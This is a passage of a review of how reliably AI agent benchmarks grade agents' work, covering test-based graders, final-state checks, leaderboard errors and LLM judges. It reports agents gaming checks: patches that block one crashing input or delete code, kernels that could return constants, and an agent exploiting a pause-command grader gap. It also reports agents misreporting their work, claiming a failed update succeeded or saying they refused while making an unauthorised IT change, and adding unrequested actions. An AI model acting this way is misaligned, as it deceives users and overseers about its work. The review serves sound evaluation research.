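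It is less clear how many of these 2,184 patches were really wrong. In the paper's main example, Django has to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches don't, so they break if the password is a number, which the original tests never tried. The difference in behaviour is real, but if the issue never mentions numeric passwords, one could argue that the new test is too broad.

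Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by having a language model find and loosen tests that are tied to the reference patch. Three models also vote on whether each deliberately altered patch is equivalent to the reference. This is weaker protection than the human review of disagreements in *UTBoost*.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that adversarial tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-benchVerified. A test counts against a patch if the patch fails it and the reference patch passes it, so here too a harmless difference from the reference could count as an error. The true rate of false passes probably lies between the small share that *UTBoost* confirmed and the fifth or quarter that the later studies report.

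Some benchmarks have a trusted program to compare the agent's code with, so they can use fuzz testing, which generates test inputs automatically instead of relying on tests that developers wrote. KernelBench uses it to grade GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It feeds random numbers to the agent's kernel and to a standard version of the same function, then compares the outputs.

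Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench tested kernels on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the arrays that contained them. A kernel that reads past the end of a smaller array could therefore pass. For some functions, the correct output is the same whatever the numbers are. One task asks for the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The average of those shares depends only on how many there are, so a kernel could return a constant without reading its input and still pass.

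To measure the effect, the researchers had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked these tests by hand. When they ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project, the share that counted as correct fell by 31 percentage points. That project's kernels may not be typical of what other agents write. Some of the rejected kernels may work at the sizes the benchmark used, which would be enough for a user who needs only those sizes.

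### Patches that stop a crash without fixing the bug

Security benchmarks often judge a patch with a single test. The test runs the patched program on a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the original flaw, usually by causing a crash. If the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. An agent can pass this test by correcting the faulty code, but also by blocking that one input or deleting the feature that crashes.

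Le and colleagues measured the difference on 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash, passed the project's existing regression tests, and passed the test the developers had added with their own fix.

One of the bugs is in PHP's range() function, which builds a list of the values between two endpoints. The function crashed if one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty array. A defensive patch could check the endpoints where the crash occurs and raise an error if either is not text. This stops the crash and passes the existing regression tests. But it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The developers' new test checks this case.

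The researchers ran three models of increasing strength on the same tasks.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing regression tests | Passed the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The strongest model stopped the crash in nearly every benchmark task, but 32.7% of the patches that did so failed the developers' test. The existing regression tests barely helped distinguish good patches from bad ones, because almost every patch passed them.

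However, OpenAI often found this kind of developer-written test too narrow, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests may be too narrow as well. So although 32.7% of patches failed the stricter test, the share that were actually bad may be lower.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies less on tests written for one particular fix. It uses fuzz testing to generate many variants of the crashing input, as well as harmless inputs. A patched program must survive all the variants, produce the same output on the harmless inputs as a program with a hand-checked reference patch, and pass the project's unit tests.

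Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% met all the conditions. The crash test also distorted the ranking. An agent built on GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the crashes and solved 42.3% of the tasks, while one built on Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped fewer crashes (77.9%) but solved more tasks (44.1%).

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 81 patches that stopped the crash but failed the fuller checks. In 41 of these, the agent had added a check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Another agent, Buttercup, prevented an overflow in a network tool by deleting the whole block of code that extracts metadata from encrypted connections.

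Comparing outputs could reject a patch over a harmless difference, so Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison. None of them had fixed the vulnerability, which is good evidence that the comparison is not too strict, at least for that agent. However, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying fault in place.

The gap between 83.1% and 45.3% is probably larger than it would be for ordinary vulnerabilities. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes a superficial fix more likely.

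### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a working patch may be useless to a project if the maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge, won't accept it. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (machine learning), one on Sphinx (documentation) and one on pytest (software testing). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

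The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The researchers told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to review the code as they normally would, but not to object to missing tests. The main analysis compares the share of patches that passed SWE-bench's grader with the share that the maintainers would also merge. It counts every patch that failed the grader as rejected.

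Maintainers disagree with one another and standards change, so the researchers mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower than the grader's on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

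The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the study can't show how much of this variation comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches did not solve the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor but also produced more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

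The first two reasons count against a patch on any reasonable view of the task. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a false pass. It is less clear whether poor code quality should count as failure. SWE-bench tasks call for a fix to an issue, and the score doesn't measure how easy the code is to maintain. Counting style as failure would also make the verdict depend on unstated preferences, which is OpenAI's complaint about narrow tests. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged.

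On the other hand, a project can't benefit from a patch that it won't merge, and somebody will have to read and change that code later. The objections also don't seem to have been mostly trivial. The researchers tried a softer standard, where a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them.

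It is probably best to report code quality separately, because a single pass rate can't measure both whether an agent can repair a fault and how much work it saves a maintainer. A working but clumsy patch should count as a success at repairing the fault, but at most a partial success at saving work, because the maintainer still has to clean it up.

The researchers argue that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues, but they don't argue that benchmarks are worthless. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after a review, so the study doesn't compare AI with people on equal terms or show that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might solve many of the quality problems.

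The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the researchers treat this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Why one study finds few false fails and another finds many

The same study also checked whether the grader rejects valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's grader, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to contradict the OpenAI audit, in which 59.4% of the problems had material faults, mostly tests that reject correct patches.

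The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests or descriptions could cause a correct patch to fail. The maintainers judged particular patches that had failed, and a patch that fails a narrow test can also be wrong.

The share of an agent's failures caused by faulty tests also depends on how strong the agent is. A weak agent fails many tasks that have good tests, so most of its failures come from incorrect code. A strong agent solves nearly all of those tasks, so most of its failures are on tasks with faulty tests. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, and each agent is as good at these tasks as at the others.

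| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks it really solves | 40% | 95% |
| Score on the benchmark | 33% | 79% |
| Tasks it fails according to the grader | 333 | 103 |
| False fails among them | 33 (10%) | 78 (76%) |

Both columns use the same benchmark, but the share of failures that are undeserved rises from a tenth in the left column to three quarters in the right. OpenAI's sample is close to the right-hand column because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model struggled with, while the maintainer study included much weaker models.

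The two studies also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a patch that works. The maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch, so a working patch with poor code did not count as a false fail. The 27 issues also come from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and pylint, sympy and Django are not among those three.

The sample of 31 patches is very small, and the researchers did not choose it at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. The sample is enough to support their main result, which hardly changes when they correct for false fails at the observed rate, but it doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified is fair to the strongest agents. When an agent that scores around 80% fails a task, it may well be worth inspecting the test before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

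## How reliable are checks of the final state on websites, desktops and databases?

Unit tests suit tasks that end in code, but when an agent has to change a setting, submit a form or rebook a flight, the grader inspects the website, computer or database the agent leaves behind. Reviews of real runs suggest that such checks rarely pass unfinished work but reject a fair amount of finished work. The checks can also miss damage elsewhere in the system, and on tasks where nothing should change, some pass an agent that did nothing. The software around the check can fail too. On one leaderboard, about half of one agent's runs never reached the grader.

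### What a state check compares

A state check is a script that runs after the agent has finished and compares chosen parts of the system with an expected state. Suppose an agent has to correct the delivery address on a shop order. The script could query the shop's database, request the order through the site's API, or open the order page and read the element that displays the address. *WebArena* uses all three methods, depending on which is feasible for the site.

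A database allows a fuller comparison. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), τ-bench compares the agent's database with the expected one using hashes, short codes computed from the contents of each table. Any difference in a table changes its hash, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not what. The benchmark of 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also reports which fields differ and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

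A check of the final state has to compare the types of values as well as their text. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn off an automatic reply. It sent the text "False" instead of the logical value False. A program that accepts text here treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the returned value and the time of the update. A check that converts both values to text before comparing them would pass this run.

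Zhu and colleagues set three requirements for a state check. The expected states should include every state a successful run can produce, the check should cover whatever should stay the same, and the target state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.

It is hard for a check to accept harmless variation and also catch unwanted changes. A script that reads only the delivery address accepts any harmless variation elsewhere, but it misses the error if the agent also cancelled another order. Comparing the whole database catches the cancellation, but it also rejects a run that left an unexpected but acceptable note on the order.

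### Correct runs that fail

The broadest evidence on wrongly failed runs comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the team audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They drew 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 93 from AgentRewardBench, whose developers had collected expert labels to compare rule-based checks with LLM judges. They shuffled the failed runs and alternated between agents or types of application so that no single one dominated the sample.

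Two language models from different companies labelled every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 of the runs on which they agreed. The reviewers worked in two independent groups and did not see the models' labels. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements. The labels for the other 46 runs come from the two models alone.

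| Benchmark | Failed runs | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with visual tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business forms) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
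| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs marked as fails, the agent had done the task. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data, and some AssistantBench runs ran into a search engine that didn't work or a human-verification page.

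The interval accounts only for sampling error, but the estimate also depends on who labelled the runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on which model or group did the labelling. The differences between benchmarks are also less certain than the table suggests. With so few runs, WorkArena's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's 21.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%.

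These figures also combine state checks with other kinds of grading. All five WebArena errors came from string matching on the agent's answer, and AssistantBench grades answers too. OSWorld and WorkArena provide the best evidence on state checks alone. OSWorld's grader wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, and WorkArena's wrongly rejected none.

Suppose a grader fails an agent on 600 of 1,000 tasks, and 10.7% of those failures are grader errors. The agent really completed about 64 more tasks, so its score should be 46.4% instead of 40%, assuming all 400 passes are correct. Dong and colleagues examined no passes, so we can't tell from their audit whether the benchmarks underrate agents overall.

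In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 361 tasks each from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired edition of OSWorld that the benchmark's developers announced in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The researchers reviewed all of the roughly 280 runs that the scripts had passed and found no false passes.

Two annotators then reviewed the failed runs. For the stronger agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one found 37 false fails and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. The scripts had scored this agent at 55.9%, which leaves about 159 failures, so roughly a fifth of those failures were false. Counting the 34 as successes would raise its score to about 65%.

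In one task, the agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepts names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not that one. In another run, the agent set Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of through the menus, and the script marked the run as a failure. In a third task, the agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the script checked only column C.

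Cui and colleagues attributed a fifth of failures to the grader, more than the 14% that Dong and colleagues found on OSWorld, but the smaller sample is compatible with both figures. The share of failures that are undeserved also tends to be larger for stronger agents, as with SWE-bench.

The absence of false passes is good evidence that the scripts seldom accept unfinished work, but weaker evidence that they catch damage the agent causes. The annotators were checking whether the agent had completed the task, and Cui and colleagues note that the decisive evidence may be in files or settings that no screenshot shows.

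Reviewers who overturn failing verdicts too readily would replace a strict grader with a lenient one. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) therefore changes a fail to a pass only if the run demonstrably met the task's requirements and was rejected because of a known fault in the grader. Its reviewers give most weight to the state of the site, then to screenshots, and never let the agent's own notes override what they can observe. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to τ-bench, attributing a failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably satisfied the customer, and failed because of a fault such as an answer key that conflicts with the database.

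A check can also become wrong after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked, because the live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions and the scripts looked for page elements that had disappeared. They estimated that this understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. That matches the share of broken tasks, so the figure seems to assume that the agent would have passed all 13, and the true loss may be smaller. Simulated websites avoid this problem, but they don't test whether an agent can cope with a site that changes.

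### Damage that nobody checks

The July audit confirmed no cases of WorkArena failing a correct run, but the benchmark's form checker can accept changes that nobody requested. Abrich tested this checker by taking correct runs and planting one error in each. He did the same for AppWorld, the benchmark whose tests missed a duplicate payment request. Both checkers were good at catching missing or wrong work, rejecting 252 of 261 such runs. In the other nine, the error was harmless because the omitted field already held the right value by default.

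The WorkArena checker, however, missed unrequested changes when it ran once after submission, passing all 36 confirmed runs in which the agent had filled in an extra form field. The benchmark has a safeguard, a script in the web page that sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the checker reads it.

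Running the checker after every field caught extra drop-down choices, but it still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. Browsers report a change to these fields only when the user moves to something else, and here the next click submitted the form. After Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the checker rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

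AppWorld's gap was narrower. Repeating the final action changed additional data in five of the 16 kinds of task Abrich tested, and the benchmark missed the repeat in two of those five. Adding one rule per kind of task to count the new records was enough to reject all six duplicates without failing any correct run.

Agents don't seem to exploit these gaps often. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request sent the same one twice, but all 29 failed, some because a test counted the requests. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) states that its checks test only for the requested state and can't detect duplicates. It reports duplicates on 2 of 200 tasks for one agent and none for another. Those tasks were short and used one platform each, so longer work across several systems may well produce more.

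A grader can look for damage systematically by comparing the whole database before and after the run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) did this for 20 tasks in customer service and IT support. The grader ignores columns that change in every run, such as timestamps, and compares the remaining differences with a list of what counts as damage in each task. In one task, for example, the agent must not proceed with a change to an IT system until an advisory board has approved it.

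Agents from every model family in the study made that change without approval in at least one run. In one family, agents made the change while saying they had refused, so a grader that read only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal. The main strength of a state check is that the database shows what happened.

Even a perfect check applies only to the run it inspects. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unauthorised change in 5 of 32 attempts, so a single test would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem.

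State checks can also miss faulty work inside the task. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (November 2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They made near-misses by removing a required step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. The grader caught every near-miss on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one and caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. Some of those it accepted may have been harmless, since skipping a step that only looks something up leaves the database correct.

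An audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate checking program for each task, found that 27 of the programs accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. The auditors confirmed each fault by running the program. One program grades the transfer of transaction records by comparing five totals. It gives full marks even if the agent assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

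Sometimes a script checks for a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites, and one attack works by making the database pause and measuring the delay. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the command somewhere it never ran. They estimate that this flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

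These findings are consistent with the clean result for passes on OSWorld-Verified, because the two studies examined different things. Cui and colleagues reviewed runs that agents happened to produce, while Zhang and colleagues searched for wrong results that a checker would accept, and so found gaps that few agents may have reached yet. The first kind of study is the right one for estimating how much current scores are inflated. Judging whether a checker is safe to use as a training reward requires the second kind as well, because training can lead an agent into gaps it would otherwise seldom reach.

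### When the correct result is no change

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request, and an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. They lack task validity because very different runs can pass. One agent might look up the fare rules, see that the ticket is non-refundable and explain this to the customer. Another might crash before its first action, and a third might promise a refund and never issue it. All three would pass because they leave the database unchanged.

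An overall score can be badly misleading when an agent can pass refusal tasks by failing to act. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks might have passed half of the refusals and half of the other tasks. But it might also have passed every refusal by failing to act and completed only 19% of the other tasks (12 of every 62). Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these agents.

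The newer benchmark, τ²-bench, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference solution changes nothing in the database for 24 of its 50 airline tasks. On 23 of those, the grader has no other check, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

A better design requires evidence that the agent decided to refuse. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, usually because the application lacks the requested feature. The research group Epoch AI explains that the agent is supposed to state that such a task is infeasible, so an empty run shouldn't pass. An agent that called every task infeasible would still pass that 8%, though, so the statement alone doesn't prove that it understood the application. A benchmark could pair each impossible task with a similar possible one, so that an agent giving the same answer to both would fail one of them.

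### Runs that never reached the grader

Everything so far assumes that the check ran. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that it did not run for much of one public comparison. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes results for the same models under different scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its steps. One scaffold, Tool-Calling, is written for τ-bench, while HAL's own Generalist is meant for many benchmarks.

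Liu compared the two on nine models and the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist trailed by 13 percentage points. The gap seemed to result from using a general-purpose agent.

The real cause was how the Generalist's conversations ended. The original τ-bench computes a score only when an episode (one complete attempt at a task) formally ends, either because the agent calls certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist typically finishes its work, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never compares the databases. HAL stored these episodes as failures. The grader had computed a score for 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

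Liu replayed the Generalist's recorded actions in the same environment, without running the agent again, and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. To test the method, Liu also replayed episodes that the grader had already scored. The replay matched the recorded verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the corrected 43% is probably a little low.

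The tie doesn't prove that the two scaffolds are equally capable. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database, and an agent passes those tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. The correction therefore includes some credit from the old loophole that lets agents pass by doing nothing, although Tool-Calling benefits from it too. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly credited episodes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so HAL had clearly recorded finished work as failure.

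The change was also smaller for individual models than the overall tie suggests. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, and many of the remaining gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with the available data.

The same archive contained two more errors. HAL's logging software records some model calls twice, once for an outer layer of the program and once for the call inside it, and the cost calculation added both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because the doubling affected some agents and not others, it distorted comparisons between them.

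The other error affects anyone who studies the trajectories. To work out the expected database, τ-bench's grader replays the reference actions through the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to its list of actions. HAL saved this list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. An LLM judge that relied on such a record could easily credit the agent with the grader's actions.

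### Scores that change with the grader

Benchmark developers keep repairing their graders, so scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 release changed most of OSWorld's task instructions and grading functions, and that the developers have since changed another 10% of the instructions. A higher score in a later year may therefore partly reflect easier or fairer tasks.

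The obvious solution is to regrade the old runs with the new grader. Liu tried this on τ²-bench, which has a command for it, and got three quite different results.

For the banking tasks, the developers had announced the new grading rules and published scores from before and after the change. Liu found that every changed verdict went from fail to pass, as one would expect from a repair. The new rules still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

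A release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Individual models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

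The telecom result was wrong. Four files came from a special mode in which the replay needs the customer's tools as well as the agent's. The command detects this mode by the agent's name, but these files used a slightly different name, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools and every call to one of them failed. The command issued warnings but still printed a score. The four scores dropped by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%.

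Liu proposes that leaderboards publish a few extra facts:

- The share of episodes that reached the grader, with ungraded episodes listed separately from failures.
- The version of the grader and of the tasks behind every score.
- A table of the verdicts that changed whenever someone re-grades old runs. The command should also stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.
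- A label on every recorded action that identifies whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it.
- Costs that count each model call once.

The graded share is probably the most useful of these for the least effort. An entry that read "30% success, 51% graded" would have made the 13-point gap look suspicious. It wouldn't have exposed the telecom error, because that grader did run, but on the wrong environment. The threshold for mismatched tool calls would catch that error.

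HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their archive within five weeks of Liu's report. By early November 2026 the leaderboard carried notes that the Generalist's airline scores were lower bounds that shouldn't be compared directly with Tool-Calling's, and that some reported costs were too high. The scores, costs and archived files had not changed, and anyone who had already downloaded them had no warning of the errors. Liu suggests putting a list of known errors inside each archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the list.

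## How well do language-model judges agree with people about what an agent did?

Unlike a state check, an LLM judge needs no answer key, so it can also grade open-ended tasks and live websites. In the main direct comparison, judges from early 2025 identified more of the successful runs than the benchmarks' own rules did, but at least three in ten of the runs they passed had failed. Newer models pass fewer failed runs but also reject more successful ones. Some purpose-built judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Judges are weakest at detecting unrequested actions, which most of the 2025 judges flagged hardly better than chance.

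### What a judge receives and what it returns

In one run from *AgentRewardBench*, a study of automatic graders for web agents, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and told the user which one it was, but never placed the order. Whether a judge can catch the missing order depends on the evidence its developers include in the prompt.

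| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent clicked and typed | Whether a click had any effect |
| Agent's stated reasoning | What the agent was trying to do | Mistakes the agent didn't notice |
| Final screenshot | The visible result | Earlier steps, and anything off the screen |
| Accessibility tree (a text outline of the page) | Labels and hidden attributes | Images and layout |
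| All screenshots | Changes along the way | Nothing visible, but the decisive image is hard to find |

The study's own judge receives the request, every action with the agent's reasoning, and the last page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. It writes out its reasoning, then answers fixed questions, including whether the agent succeeded, took unnecessary actions or repeated actions without making progress. A GPT-4o judge passed the cereal run on the grounds that the agent had purchased the product.

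Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 62.1% with the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and 60.7% with neither. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) always included the decisive screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered the judge's F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Adding the same amount of meaningless image noise did not lower it, so the problem seems to be competing evidence and not just a long prompt.

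A bare question such as "Did the agent succeed?" also leaves the judge to work out what success requires. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) adds a hint to the request, for example that success means the user's comment appears on the post's page. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into grading notes, short statements such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and the judge decides on one note at a time.

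Writing such criteria for every task is slow, so some developers have a language model write the rubric. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe three problems with these rubrics. When a user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify, the rubric also required ticket information and links. In other rubrics, the agent lost points on several later criteria because of one early mistake. And when a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, it produced criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The researchers now generate the rubric before the judge receives the run, and they score each criterion independently. By their informal estimate, better rubrics produced about half of their judge's gain in agreement with people.

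A judge's verdict can be a pass or fail, a rating, or a share of the available points. Converting a rating to a pass or fail requires a cut-off, and a higher cut-off makes the judge stricter. One judge in *AgentRewardBench* rates runs from 1 to 5 and passes those that score at least 4. Developers may also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict or the median score.

Some judges are agents themselves. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), judge agents work in a container that holds the run's final files, so they can open a spreadsheet instead of relying on a picture of it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agent judges agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for judges given simple prompts.

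### Rules and judges on the same runs

*AgentRewardBench* collected 1,302 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++. Six specialists in web agents labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetition, and settled disagreements by discussion. A second specialist labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

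The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of each benchmark's official rules. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For the 1,106 runs in the test set, these percentages imply the following counts.

| | Runs passed | Correct passes | False passes | Successes missed | Reported success rate |
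|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 295 | | | | 26.7% |
| Official rules | 197 | 165 | 32 | 130 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o judge | 351 | 245 | 106 | 50 | 31.7% |

The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For the rules, recall divided by precision is 0.67, so they reported only two thirds of the agents' real success. For the judge, it is 1.19, so the judge overstated success by about a fifth. The judge's total is closer to the truth, but partly because 50 missed successes offset 106 false passes. That offset doesn't help anyone who wants to train an agent on the passed runs, because 30% of those runs are failures.

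How much the judge overstates success also varies between agents, which matters more for a ranking. The GPT-4o judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 9.4 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by only 0.5. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5-VL (42.3% to 33.3%), but the rule-based checks (29.5% to 25.6%) and the judge (52.6% to 50.0%) both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. Across all five benchmarks together, the judge ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts, while the rule-based checks put Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

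Rules sometimes catch most successes. On WorkArena, where a program can inspect a submitted form, they had 100% precision and 91.9% recall, so an LLM judge had little to add.

The specialists may have labelled runs somewhat generously. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 finished runs that the specialists had labelled successful and disputed eight. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. If the expert is right about such cases, the judges' true precision is lower than the published figures, and the rules' recall may be higher, because some of the "successes" the rules rejected would be failures.

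### Actions nobody asked for

*AgentRewardBench* also has a question about side effects. GPT-4o mini, the judge tested with different inputs, had a precision of about 7% on this question. Across all the judges that answered it, precision ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%.

The recall figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, which is also the precision a judge would have if it flagged runs at random. GPT-4o mini with the accessibility tree caught 51 of the 72 but flagged roughly 700 runs. GPT-4o caught 66 but flagged more than three quarters of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than chance, with a precision of 14.1%, but it missed more than half of the runs with side effects.

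The wording of the question probably contributed to the judges' errors, since a literal reader could count almost any detour as an unnecessary action that "could lead to unintended side effects". The same judges were much better at recognising repetition, where GPT-4o had 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall. Still, a side-effect flag from one of these judges is very weak evidence of whether the agent stayed within its instructions. Where a database exists, comparing it before and after the run gives far better evidence.

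Rosset and colleagues check for side effects in a separate pass over the trajectory, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong. In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the shopping cart. Their judge adds a new criterion for an unrequested action like this and normally fails the run.

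### Newer judges are stricter

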